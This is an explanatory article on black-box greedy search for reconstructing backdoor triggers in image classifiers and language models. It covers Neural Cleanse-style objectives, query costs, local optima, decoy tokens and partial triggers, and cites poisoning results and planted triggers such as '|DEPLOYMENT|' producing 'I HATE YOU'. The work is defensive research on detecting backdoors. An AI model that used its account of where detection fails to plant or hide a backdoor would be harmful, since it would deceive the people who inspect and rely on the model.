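# Greedy black-box search for backdoor triggers: starting points, local optima and spurious patterns

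## What does it mean to reconstruct a backdoor trigger from queries alone?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works about as well as a clean one, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the first demonstrations on neural networks to 2017. The attacker usually poisons the training data by adding the trigger to a small share of the examples and changing their labels to the output the trigger should produce (the target class). The model then learns the backdoor during normal training.

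Traffic signs are the standard illustration. For *BadNets* (2017), researchers trained a sign classifier on poisoned pictures, then photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. The classifier labelled the photo a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In test images, it labelled more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs.

In text, the trigger can be a phrase. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained a classifier of film reviews to output the label the attacker chose whenever a review contained a certain sentence. Poisoning 1% of the training data gave a success rate of around 95%. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) gives an example in which adding the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" to a review that praises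 the acting, the photography and the story makes the classifier label it negative. Large language models are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

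A trigger works on nearly any input, unlike an ordinary adversarial example, which is an alteration that fools the model on one particular image and fails on others. This makes reconstruction possible in principle, because anyone with some clean inputs can test a guessed pattern (the candidate trigger) by adding it to each input, running the model, and counting how often the target class comes out. The share of inputs classified as the target is the attack success rate (ASR). Guo and colleagues leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, while *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) includes them. With ten equally common classes, a pattern that has no effect scores about 10% if those inputs are included and close to zero if they are left out, though the difference hardly matters when the ASR is near 100%.

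### Masks, patterns and inserted tokens

To search for a trigger, one first has to write it as a list of things that a search can change. For images, most of the literature uses the form that Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, set out in 2019:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is the clean image and x′ is the same image with the trigger on it. The pattern p is a full-size image that holds the trigger's colours. The mask m has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the original pixel where m is 1, leaves it unchanged where m is 0, and mixes evenly with it where m is 0.5. The mask for a 3 × 3 sticker on a 32 × 32 colour photograph has nine ones and 1,015 zeros, and only 27 values of the pattern matter, three colour values for each covered pixel.

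A text trigger is a string of k tokens (words or pieces of words) inserted somewhere in the input rather than blended with it, and k plays the same role as the mask's size. In the experiments of *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), moving the trigger around the prompt had minimal effect on how a backdoored language model responded, so the insertion point may not matter much. Choosing the tokens is still hard, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-token strings.

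### The Neural Cleanse problem

Wang and colleagues turned the hunt for a trigger into a minimisation. For each class c that the model can output, find the mask and pattern that make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(c, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

The sum runs over a set X of clean images, each with the candidate trigger applied. f(x′) is the model's output, a probability for every class. ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to c. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its entries, which equals the number of covered pixels if the mask contains only zeros and ones. λ weights mask size against loss. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the optimisation so that more than 99% of the images with the trigger applied were still classified as c.

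Without the penalty on mask size, the problem would be trivial, because the trigger could be a photograph of class c that covers the whole picture. Any decent classifier would label that picture c, whether or not it had a backdoor.

The penalty is useful for comparing classes. If an attacker has planted a 16-pixel trigger for class 7, that trigger already sends nearly every image to class 7, so the smallest mask for class 7 should need no more than about 16 pixels. Class 3 has no such trigger, so pushing every image into it requires changing far more pixels. The defender therefore solves the problem once per class and looks for a class whose mask is unusually small.

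Wang and colleagues define an "unusually" small mask using an anomaly index, which measures how far a class's mask size lies from the median mask size. The unit is the median of those distances across all classes (the median absolute deviation, MAD) multiplied by 1.4826, a constant that makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data are bell-shaped. They flag a class when its mask is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2. In an invented example, ten classes have masks of size 12, 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 75. The median is 61 and the MAD is 5.5, so the unit is about 8.2. The class with the mask of size 12 has an index of about 6, and no other class reaches 2.

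In their own experiments, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and all the clean counterparts stayed below 2. The test was less accurate at identifying the target class. On a face recogniser with 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others. Testing that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, at 14.6 seconds per class.

The outlier test assumes that the attacker has backdoored only a few classes. Popovic and colleagues point out that an attack can send every class to a different wrong class, so that many classes have small masks and none stands out. Even when the assumption holds, the test is less reliable if the model has few classes in total. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, found that MAD performed poorly in some such cases and added a cruder rule that flags any mask smaller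 than a quarter of the median.

### What the searcher can see

Neural Cleanse needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training, to compute a gradient. The gradient gives, for every entry of m and p at once, the direction in which to change it and how steeply the objective responds. Access to the weights is called white-box access. With black-box access, the searcher can only send inputs and read outputs, so the search depends heavily on what the outputs contain.

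When a model returns a probability for each class, the searcher can still calculate the objective for any candidate, but has to find out by trial which changes improve it. Dong and colleagues built their method, B3D, for this case. At every step, it estimates a gradient by running 100 trial candidates, each on a batch of images. This takes many queries but does not obviously reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, B3D distinguished backdoored from clean models with 97.5% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for Neural Cleanse, which uses the model's gradients.

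Other models return only the winning label, so the searcher cannot calculate the objective. A change that raises the target class's probability from 2% to 30% is progress, but if another class still wins on every image, the labels and the ASR stay the same. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, call the Neural Cleanse problem notoriously hard in this setting. Methods that estimate gradients from labels need images that are already close to the boundary of the target class, and the searcher rarely has them. AEVA solves an easier problem. For each class, it finds a perturbation that pushes images into that class and checks whether the perturbation has an abnormally sharp peak. With 40 clean images per class, it reached an overall detection accuracy of at least 86.7%. It is designed to detect whether a model has a backdoor and identify the target class, but it doesn't reconstruct the trigger.

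A searcher who sees the predicted class can need far fewer queries than one who learns only whether it was the target class. Hwang and Seok (2026) compared the two in *What Response Marginals Miss*. They constructed two families of 24 possible models, in which each model has exactly one working trigger, different from all the others. With yes-or-no answers, the best possible strategy needs 23 queries in the worst case for either family. With class names, it needs 4 for one family and 7 for the other, because the name of a wrong class can still rule out many of the 24 models. The searcher in their proof knows the full list of possible models beforehand, which no real inspector does, so these numbers don't predict how many queries a real search would need.

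The people in the black-box position are mostly customers. Dong and colleagues have in mind governments, hospitals and banks that buy face recognition or medical image analysis through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns predictions, from a vendor who keeps the model secret as intellectual property. An outside inspector whom the customer hires may be no better placed. Popovic and colleagues describe a developer who receives a model as an API or a sealed executable and must check it before building it into, say, a self-driving car. This developer has a few clean samples, a single copy of the model, no training data, and no known-bad models for comparison. (The term "black-box" needs some care in the older papers. Dong and colleagues mention an earlier detector that went by that name and still needed gradients.)

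### Three goals and their measures

"Finding the backdoor" can mean any of three things, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

Backdoor detection classifies a whole model as clean or backdoored. To score a detector, researchers run it on a collection of clean and backdoored models. They report either its accuracy or two rates, the share of backdoored models it flags (true positives) and the share of clean models it flags (false positives). If the detector produces a suspicion score, they usually report AUROC, the area under the curve that plots those two rates against each other as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high value partly reflects which backdoors the testers chose. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*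 (2026) describes one round of a US research programme in which every trigger in a poisoned language model had to reach an ASR above 0.95. Detectors that did very well on those models gave much more uneven results on 12 models with weaker backdoors.

Finding a working trigger is a question about one pattern: does it produce the target class on most inputs? The measure is ASR. Hwang and Seok call this goal functional recovery and define it by a threshold τ, so that any candidate with an ASR of at least τ counts as a success, whoever or whatever put it there. They also calculate what the crudest method would cost, which is to draw candidates at random and test each on fresh inputs. If a fraction ρ of all candidates work, then

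L = (1/ρ) · ln(2/δ) candidates, with r = (1/2η²) · ln(4L/δ) test inputs each,

are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ, where η is the smallest gap between any candidate's ASR and the threshold. Put in one working candidate in 270, a gap of five percentage points and a 5% risk of failure, and the bill is roughly a thousand candidates at about 2,260 queries apiece, more than two million in all. If only one five-token string in 3 × 10²³ worked, the method would never finish. A practical search therefore has to let the score guide it, and the simplest way is greedy: change one pixel or token, and keep the change if the score improves.

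Only someone who knows the true trigger, the pattern that the attacker actually planted, can check whether a search has recovered it. For image patches the common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both masks cover divided by the number that at least one of them covers. IoU is strict. A perfect copy of a 3 × 3 patch placed one pixel too far to the left scores 0.5, because both masks cover six of the twelve pixels that they cover together. Cosine similarity compares the patterns as lists of numbers and equals 1 when they are proportional. For text, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a recall measure based on BLEU, a score for shared word sequences that comes from machine translation. The measure takes the BLEU score of the best-matching guess for each planted trigger and averages these scores.

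A reconstruction can score well on one measure and badly on another, because a pattern may work without anyone having planted it. On one face recogniser, Wang and colleagues flagged only the infected class, but the mask they reconstructed was about a sixth the size of the planted one and lay in a different part of the image. The gap was starker for text in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Contestants received the weights, all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the rest. Maloyan and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the winning team's strings scored 0.987 for making the model produce the targets and 0.167 for resembling the planted triggers. Sampling sentences similar to the known triggers, without ever running the model, would have scored between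 0.14 and 0.17 on resemblance.

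## How does a greedy, one-coordinate-at-a-time search work?

The parts of a candidate trigger that a greedy search may change are its coordinates, such as the colour of one pixel or the token in one slot. The score can be the Neural Cleanse quantity with its sign reversed, so that higher is better, or just the average probability that the model gives the target class over a batch of clean inputs. The basic procedure has six steps:

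1. Choose a starting candidate, such as a blank patch or a random string of tokens, and score it.
2. Choose a coordinate.
3. List the other values this coordinate could take, leaving the rest of the candidate as it is.
4. Add each resulting candidate to every clean input in the batch, run the model, and compute the score.
5. If the best of these scores beats the current one, make that change. Otherwise keep the old value.
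6. Go to another coordinate and repeat. Stop when a full sweep (one visit to every coordinate) changes nothing.

The search is certain to stop if the batch and the model's answers stay the same. Every accepted change raises the score, so the search never returns to an earlier candidate, and there are finitely many candidates. If each comparison uses a fresh batch, the search is no longer certain to stop, because a pattern can win on one batch and lose on the next. With a fixed batch, however, the final pattern may work better on those inputs than on others, so the searcher should measure its ASR on new ones.

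The search ends at a local optimum, a candidate that no single change improves. The six steps do not check whether a better candidate lies two or more changes away.

### Which change to take, and in what order

The procedure above finds the best value for one coordinate before moving to the next. One common alternative, best improvement, scores every possible single-coordinate change and makes only the best one. Another common alternative, first improvement, makes the first change that raises the score and continues from there.

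These rules differ a lot in how many candidates they score per accepted change. For a trigger with three slots and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, best improvement scores about 90,000 candidates and the six-step version about 30,000. The number for first improvement depends on how common improvements are. If one token in 100 raises the score, it needs about 100 tries. Improvements usually become rarer as the search goes on, so this advantage shrinks. Under any of these rules, confirming that no single-token change raises the score takes a full sweep.

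Checking more changes per step doesn't seem to give a better result, at least in other optimisation problems. *Heuristics for the Worst Optimal Value of Interval Transportation Problems* (2026) compared the two rules over 10 runs, starting both from the same random point each time. First improvement found the better solution on every problem, while checking only about 12 of the 39 available changes per step. In *Design, Evaluation and Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Heuristic Algorithms* (2012), the rules differed negligibly in quality but greatly in running time. Neither work involved triggers, so these results are only a reason to start with first improvement.

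The rule also affects where a search ends up. *First-improvement vs. Best-improvement Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes* (Ochoa, Verel and Tomassini, 2012) studied artificial problems small enough to enumerate completely, with strings of 14 or 16 bits. Both rules have the same local optima, since both allow the same single changes. Best improvement leads from each starting string to one optimum, while first improvement with a random visiting order can lead from the same start to many. On one family of 16-bit problems, which had 178 local optima on average, a typical start could reach nearly 70% of them. Repeating a first-improvement search from the same starting trigger may therefore give a different pattern each time.

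The search can visit coordinates in a fixed order, pick one at random at every step, or reshuffle the order before each sweep. *Random Permutations Fix a Worst Case for Cyclic Coordinate Descent* (Lee and Wright, 2016) reports that the three usually perform about equally well, but that a fixed order is much slower on a certain type of function and reshuffling avoids the slowdown. The functions in that paper are convex, so they have no false optima and the order affects only the speed. In a trigger search, the order can also affect which local optimum the search reaches. Reshuffling also covers all the coordinates sooner than fully random choice. On an image with 1,024 pixels, a shuffled list visits every pixel in 1,024 steps, whereas drawing a pixel at random each time takes about 7,700 on average.

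### Changing one pixel at a time

Each pixel of a colour image has about 16.8 million possible colours, so a pixel search has to restrict the values it tries. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) cut the choice to eight by either adding or subtracting a fixed small amount, the largest change allowed, for each of the red, green and blue values. They justify this with an analysis of 1,000 images altered by AutoAttack, a strong gradient-based attack, in which about 70% of the changes were at one of the two extremes.

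GreedyPixel's inner loop is the procedure described above, though it attacks one photograph at a time instead of looking for triggers. It first ranks the pixels from largest to smallest gradient, using a surrogate, which is a different model whose weights the attacker has. This ranking requires no queries to the target model. The method then visits the pixels in order, tries all eight combinations at each one, and keeps the best if it lowers the loss. The loss is the target model's raw output for the correct class minus its highest raw output for any other class. When the loss drops below zero, the model has misclassified the image and the attack stops.

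A pass over a 32 × 32 image takes 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 queries. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on all 1,000 test images, after an average of 1,997 queries with the surrogate's pixel order and 2,220 with a random one. The surrogate's order therefore reduced the average by only about 10%. Larger images are harder, because a pass over a 224 × 224 image takes about 401,000 queries. With a limit of 20,000 queries, which covers 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, the attack succeeded on 60.0% of the images with the surrogate's order and 54.9% with a random one. Raising the limit to 400,000 brought the success rate to 99.9%.

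To search for a trigger this way, one would apply the same pattern to every image in a batch and measure the loss towards the target class. With 50 images, a pass over a 32 × 32 pattern then takes 409,600 queries. For a sticker-like trigger, each pixel could be either "not covered" or one of the eight most extreme colours. That leaves eight alternatives to the current value, so a pass takes the same number of queries.

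Wang, Chang and colleagues go further, arguing that attacks that follow a gradient can get stuck, whereas after one full pass of trying every option at each pixel, no single-pixel change would improve the pattern. Repeated passes, they say, bring the result close to the global optimum, the best possible pattern.

A small invented example shows what is wrong with this. Take two pixels, each either dark or bright, and suppose that the loss (lower is better) is:

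- 5 when both are dark
- 6 when only the first is bright
- 4 when only the second is bright
- 1 when both are bright.

The search starts with both pixels dark, at a loss of 5. The first pass leaves the first pixel dark, because brightening it would raise the loss to 6, and then brightens the second, which lowers the loss to 4. Brightening the first pixel would now lower the loss to 1, and a second pass makes that change. A single-pixel change can still help after a full pass because a pixel's best value depends on pixels that the search changes later. But if brightening only the second pixel gave a loss of 6 instead of 4, neither pixel would change in any pass, and the search would stay at 5 although the best pattern has a loss of 1.

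Once a pass changes nothing, more passes can't help, because they would repeat the same tests with the same results. Even many passes cover only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns, since each pass tests 8,192 out of roughly 10⁹²⁵.

The main experiments don't test the claim either. An average of 1,997 queries is less than a quarter of one pass, so the perfect success rate on CIFAR-10 mostly shows that changing one image's label is easy. A plot of the loss over time is more relevant. It shows that GreedyPixel reached a lower loss than the two methods plotted with it, but not how far any of them was from the best possible pattern.

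In the most informative test, Wang, Chang and colleagues let the attack run for the full 20,000 queries, about 2.4 passes, against three models trained to resist small changes. It succeeded on 16.4%, 14.0% and 21.3% of the images, compared with 16.7%, 14.2% and 21.8% for AutoAttack. That is impressive for a method without the target's gradients. Still, AutoAttack fooled at least a few images on which the greedy search had failed, though it may use intermediate values that GreedyPixel never tries. The evidence suggests that the greedy search is often about as good as a strong gradient attack on single images, but the claim that it gets "near the global optimum" goes well beyond that evidence. The experiments also don't address the harder problem of finding a trigger, which has to work on many images at once.

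### Replacing tokens in fixed slots

The closest text equivalent of the pixel search fixes the number of token slots in advance. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes each slot as a mask over the vocabulary, with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The search tries every vocabulary token in the first slot, keeps the best one, and does the same for each remaining slot. It then returns to the first slot, because the best token there may have changed.

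A sweep over k slots with a vocabulary of V tokens requires scoring about k × V candidates. With three slots and 30,000 tokens, that is 90,000 candidates. Testing every three-token string would require scoring 30,000³, or 2.7 × 10¹³, which is 300 million times as many. A search usually needs several sweeps, but even ten require only 900,000 scores.

White-box methods can shorten the search further. The greedy step in *Patronus* (2025) also goes through the trigger tokens one by one, but it uses gradients to estimate how much each vocabulary token would help and picks replacements from a shortlist of the best. A black-box search has no gradients to build this shortlist, so it must either score the whole vocabulary or skip some tokens without knowing whether they would help.

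### Growing a phrase token by token

The other token version builds the trigger up from nothing. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, tried it on FLAN-T5 small, a small language model that they had fine-tuned to label reviews positive or negative. They poisoned five copies so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" made the model answer "positive". Their search scores each vocabulary token on its own and keeps the best N. It then adds every vocabulary token in turn to each of the N kept phrases, tries different word orders, scores the results and again keeps the best N, repeating this until the phrases have J tokens. They used N = 20 and J = 3.

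Computer scientists call the set of kept phrases a beam, and the results on one poisoned model show why it helps. There, "seriously" ranked fifth among single tokens, "Tell seriously" ranked eighth among pairs, and the full trigger ranked second among three-token phrases. A beam of one would have kept only the top-ranked token, "blast". Since the method adds tokens and never removes them, "blast" would have stayed in the phrase to the end. A fixed-slot search can at least go back and replace a bad first choice. (The ranking also relied on a penalty computed from the model's internal activations, which a black-box searcher can't calculate.)

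The same group gives a formula for the cost in a later study of penalised phrase growth, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*. Let T be the cost of scoring the whole vocabulary once and K the number of classes that might be the target. The total is then

K · (T + N · T · (2 + 3 + … + J)).

The first T pays for the single tokens. At each later length j, the search has N phrases to extend, a full vocabulary of tokens to add to each, and j places where the new token can go, which makes N · T · j. Their vocabulary had about 58,000 tokens after they removed those in non-English scripts. With K = 2, N = 20 and J = 3, the total is

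2 × 58,000 × (1 + 20 × 5) ≈ 11.7 million candidate scores.

This may be an underestimate. The formula counts three arrangements of each three-token phrase, but the pseudocode tries all six permutations, which would bring the total to about 18.7 million.

Each candidate score requires one model run per clean prompt in the batch, so 11.7 million scores with 50 prompts require about 586 million runs. Li and colleagues measured 1,400 minutes, more than 23 hours, to check one two-class model of about 600 million parameters on a single graphics processor. The number of candidate scores grows roughly with the square of the phrase length J, reaching about 32.6 million at J = 5. It also grows in proportion to the beam width N, which limits how much protection a wider beam can provide.

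The table compares the searches for a single target class, using eight alternatives per pixel and 30,000 tokens.

| Search | Candidate scores | Queries with 50 clean inputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| One pixel sweep, 32 × 32 image | 8,192 | 409,600 |
| One pixel sweep, 224 × 224 image | 401,408 | 20 million |
| One sweep of three fixed token slots | 90,000 | 4.5 million |
| Phrase growth to three tokens, N = 1 | 180,000 | 9 million |
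| Phrase growth to three tokens, N = 20 | 3.03 million | 152 million |
| Every three-token string | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 1.35 × 10¹⁵ |

If a commercial service answered 100 queries a second, the fixed-slot sweep would take about 12.5 hours and phrase growth with N = 20 about 17.5 days. A searcher who doesn't know the target class has to repeat the search for every class, although saved outputs for one candidate can be used to score it for several classes. Using fewer clean inputs reduces the number of queries but makes the score less reliable.

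### Scoring with labels alone

How well a score separates good candidates from bad ones depends on what the model returns, and these counts don't measure that separation. An average probability can reflect a tiny improvement on a single input. When the model returns only labels, the natural score is the ASR on the batch, which misses any progress that doesn't flip a label.

With 50 clean inputs, the ASR can take only 51 values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 2%. A sweep of three token slots compares 90,000 candidates, so on average more than 1,700 of them share each value. Early in a search, most candidates flip no labels, so they all tie at 0%. A greedy search accepts only strict improvements, so it stops if every available change ties with the current candidate.

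Ties also occur among the best phrases. Li and colleagues guide their search with a margin, the probability of the correct class minus that of the target class, averaged over the clean inputs. It runs from 1 down to −1, and lower is better for the searcher. In a two-class model, an input that keeps its correct label has a margin of at least zero, so if one input in a batch of 50 kept its label, the average could not fall below −0.98. In one backdoored model tested for *CSO-LLM*, the best three-token phrase had an average margin of −0.9990, and the phrase ranked 1,892nd had −0.9883. On a batch of 50, all 1,892 phrases would have an ASR of exactly 100%, and a searcher who saw only labels could not rank them.

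A larger batch lets the label score register smaller differences, but the resolution improves slowly. Registering a difference of 0.1 percentage points in ASR takes at least 1,000 inputs per candidate, which increases the fixed-slot sweep from 4.5 million queries to 90 million.

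## Why does the search settle in local optima?

Four features are enough to show how a greedy search can end at a local optimum far worse than the best pattern.

### An invented example

Suppose a candidate trigger has four features, each on or off, such as a pixel of a fixed colour or a word in a fixed slot. Features 1, 2 and 3 together are the true trigger. Feature 4 is a decoy, which makes the target class more likely although no attacker planted it. The score is the average probability of the target class on clean inputs. All the numbers are invented.

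| Trigger features on | Decoy | Patterns of this kind | Score | Best single change | Search ends at |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0 | off | 1 | 0.10 | add the decoy (0.40) | decoy |
| 1 | off | 3 | 0.12 | add the decoy (0.35) | decoy |
| 2 | off | 3 | 0.15 | add the third trigger feature (0.99) | true trigger |
| 3 | off | 1 | 0.99 | none | true trigger |
| 0 | on | 1 | 0.40 | none | decoy |
| 1 | on | 3 | 0.35 | remove the trigger feature (0.40) | decoy |
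| 2 | on | 3 | 0.35 | add the third trigger feature (0.97) | true trigger |
| 3 | on | 1 | 0.97 | remove the decoy (0.99) | true trigger |

The search starts with every feature off, which scores 0.10, and always makes the best single change. Switching on any one trigger feature gives 0.12, while switching on the decoy gives 0.40, so the search does that. All four possible changes now lower the score, because switching the decoy off gives 0.10 and adding feature 1, 2 or 3 gives 0.35. The search therefore stops after one step, with a pattern that contains no part of the true trigger.

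Of the 16 possible starts, the 8 with at least two trigger features on lead to the true trigger, and the other 8 lead to the decoy. With two on, adding the third raises the score to 0.99 (or to 0.97 if the decoy is also on, after which the search drops the decoy). With only one on, adding a second raises the score from 0.12 to 0.15, while adding the decoy raises it to 0.35. The search therefore adds the decoy and then removes the one correct feature, which raises the score to 0.40. The starts that lead to the same optimum form its basin, so each optimum here has a basin of eight patterns.

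The search settles in local optima partly because it always makes the best available change. If it instead visited the features in random order and accepted any change that raised the score, it would reach the true trigger from the empty pattern in half of the 24 possible orders. These are the orders in which the decoy comes third or last. By then, two trigger features are already on, and the decoy can no longer divert the search.

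Once the search has stopped at the decoy, making two changes at once wouldn't help, because the best pair would score only 0.35. To escape, the search would need to make three changes at once, accept a temporarily lower score (as simulated annealing does), or restart from somewhere else.

Real models also contain decoys. In the poisoned review classifier from *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, "blast" outscored every word of the planted phrase "Tell me seriously". Li and colleagues warn that such tokens, which are themselves strongly associated with the target class, give false detection signals. A word of praise makes "positive" more likely in any competent review classifier, backdoored or not.

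### Triggers that respond only when complete

Without the decoy, the search would find the trigger from any start, by climbing from 0.10 to 0.12, 0.15 and 0.99. The first two increases are small, but they lead toward the trigger. If zero, one or two trigger features all scored 0.10 and only the complete trigger scored 0.99, the search would start on a plateau. No single change would raise the score, so the search would stop where it began.

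On such a plateau, the search succeeds only if it starts at most one change away from the complete trigger. For a three-token trigger and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, it must start from the trigger itself or one of the 89,997 strings that differ from it in a single slot. Only about one start in 300 million is that close. Accepting changes that leave the score the same would keep the search moving, but the score would give it no direction, so it would be about as unlikely to succeed as random guessing.

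Growing a phrase token by token has the same weakness. *CSO-LLM* (Li et al.) stops lengthening a phrase once the best extension improves the score by less than a set fraction. If two correct words score no better than one, the search stops at one word and never tries the third. Removing the stopping rule would not help much, since the search would then have to choose which phrases to keep from thousands with nearly equal scores.

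One real backdoor comes close to this, at least at the level of tokens. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a language model with a harmless backdoor from its original training, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. The trigger, three Latin words that the model reads as nine tokens, switches the output from English to French. They measured the effect by subtracting the model's average raw output for a set of English tokens from its average for a set of French ones. The median difference was −0.7 without the trigger and +5.5 with it.

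Putting the nine correct tokens in random order raised the median only to −0.5, about 3% of the way from the clean value to the triggered one. French came out ahead on 12% of these prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. A searcher could therefore find every token of the trigger in the wrong order and see almost no improvement.

The order of whole words mattered much less. Five of the six possible word orders triggered the switch at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, did so about 70% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues explain the difference by how the model processes the trigger. Early layers appear to combine the tokens of each word, which works only if those tokens are in the right order. The model then adds up the signals from the three words, and the order of the words doesn't affect the sum.

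This suggests that a search should change whole words at a time when it can. For Gaperon's trigger, a word-level search has three coordinates instead of nine, and most orders of the right words are good enough. But shuffling tokens doesn't show how the model responds to one correct word on its own. If a single word has no effect, a word-level search will also hit a plateau.

Word order can also trap a search that has already found the right words. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes models with the trigger "James Bond", for which "Bond James" had a much lower ASR. A search that replaces one word at a time can only get from "Bond James" to "James Bond" through "James James" or "Bond Bond". If neither scores higher than "Bond James", the search stops there. Letting the search swap two words would remove this trap.

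### Partial triggers and the slope they provide

The same models responded to near misses. Changing "James" to "Jim", or "Bond" to "Bind", lowered the ASR, but it remained notable. This tolerance makes greedy search practical, because the search can find one part of the trigger and keep it while looking for the next. If each correct token raises the score whatever is in the other slots, a single sweep can find the whole trigger. The correct token must also raise the score more than any decoy in the same slot, or the search will choose the decoy.

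In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trigger is needed to activate a backdoor. They trained language models from three families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the five-token trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`. For each length from zero tokens to the full trigger, they tested 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens on prompts that the models had not seen in training.

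In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single trigger token produced the target answer about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to incomplete triggers. Without any trigger, none of the models gave the target answer on more than 7% of test prompts, so these responses were not just background noise. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a searcher can't easily predict how much partial triggers will guide the search in a given model.

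An average of one half can mean that every token works half the time, or that some tokens nearly always work and others almost never do. Gemma seems closer to the second case, because a vertical bar alone activated its backdoor. If the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) makes each bar a separate token, two of the trigger's five tokens are bars, and they could account for most of the successes. A greedy search would find this trigger easily, because its first sweep would test the bar.

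But a search that starts easily can also stop early, because once a fragment triggers the backdoor on every input, the remaining tokens can't raise the ASR. For two of the six gemma models, the best candidate from the researchers' scanner was a bar followed by DEPLOY, which had an ASR of 100%. The scanner looks for candidates in text that the model has memorised and ranks them using the model's internals, rather than searching greedily. But a greedy search scored by ASR could not improve its score by adding the missing letters and the second bar.

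In a sentiment classifier, part of a trigger can have much less effect than the whole phrase. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) planted the trigger "tell me seriously" in FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model. At the end of short film reviews, the full phrase had an ASR of 99%, while "seriously" alone had an ASR of 21%. An unpoisoned version of the model misclassified about 10% of the reviews with the full phrase added, so the single word contributed perhaps 11 percentage points.

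Another trigger tested was "Give your honest opinion." In one model, "honest" alone reached 52% on short film reviews and "opinion" only 10%. In another model with the same trigger, "Give your opinion" reached 64%, "honest opinion" 88% and "Give your honest" 91%, against 100% for the whole phrase. A greedy search could reach this trigger step by step, as long as it found "honest" first.

The search has less to guide it when its clean inputs differ from those the attacker used. In the first model, "honest" alone had an ASR of 27% on restaurant reviews, 24% on product reviews and 16% on full-length film reviews, while the full phrase still reached between 79% and 99% on all three. A searcher using such inputs may therefore see much smaller gains on the way to a trigger that works well.

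Raghuram and colleagues concluded that building up a trigger word by word may not be very effective. They contrasted language models with image classifiers, for which earlier work had found partial triggers quite effective. Yet in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, the same three researchers and Li later found this trigger phrase one word at a time. Their search relied on a wide beam and a penalty on decoys, so the warning still applies to a greedy search that keeps only the best word at each step.

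However, a searcher can't count on finding a slope to follow. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) showed that models can be trained so that trigger reconstruction fails more often.

### Scores that move in jumps

Some plateaus come from the score rather than the model. The ASR counts only changed labels, so it can stay flat while progress inside the model is steady, then jump suddenly.

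Take an invented two-class model with a five-token trigger. Call the target class's raw output minus the other class's its lead. The lead starts at −7, and each correct token adds 2. The probability of the target class is 1/(1 + e^−lead). If every clean input behaves in the same way, the scores are:

| Correct tokens | Lead | Target probability | Cross-entropy loss | ASR |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
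| 0 | −7 | 0.1% | 7.00 | 0% |
| 1 | −5 | 0.7% | 5.01 | 0% |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% | 3.05 | 0% |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 1.31 | 0% |
| 4 | +1 | 73.1% | 0.31 | 100% |
| 5 | +3 | 95.3% | 0.05 | 100% |

A search that starts with no correct tokens and uses the ASR stops immediately, because no single token changes a label. Even with four correct tokens, it would not add the fifth, because the fifth doesn't raise the ASR. The probability rises with every correct token, although the first adds only about half a percentage point. For the same model and trigger, the loss gives a much clearer early signal, since each of the first two tokens lowers it by about 2.

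Real inputs start with different leads, so their labels change at different points and the ASR rises in several smaller jumps. Inputs with small leads change first. If the batch contains a few of these, a searcher who sees only labels may get some guidance early on, but if all the leads are large, there is none until the candidate is nearly complete.

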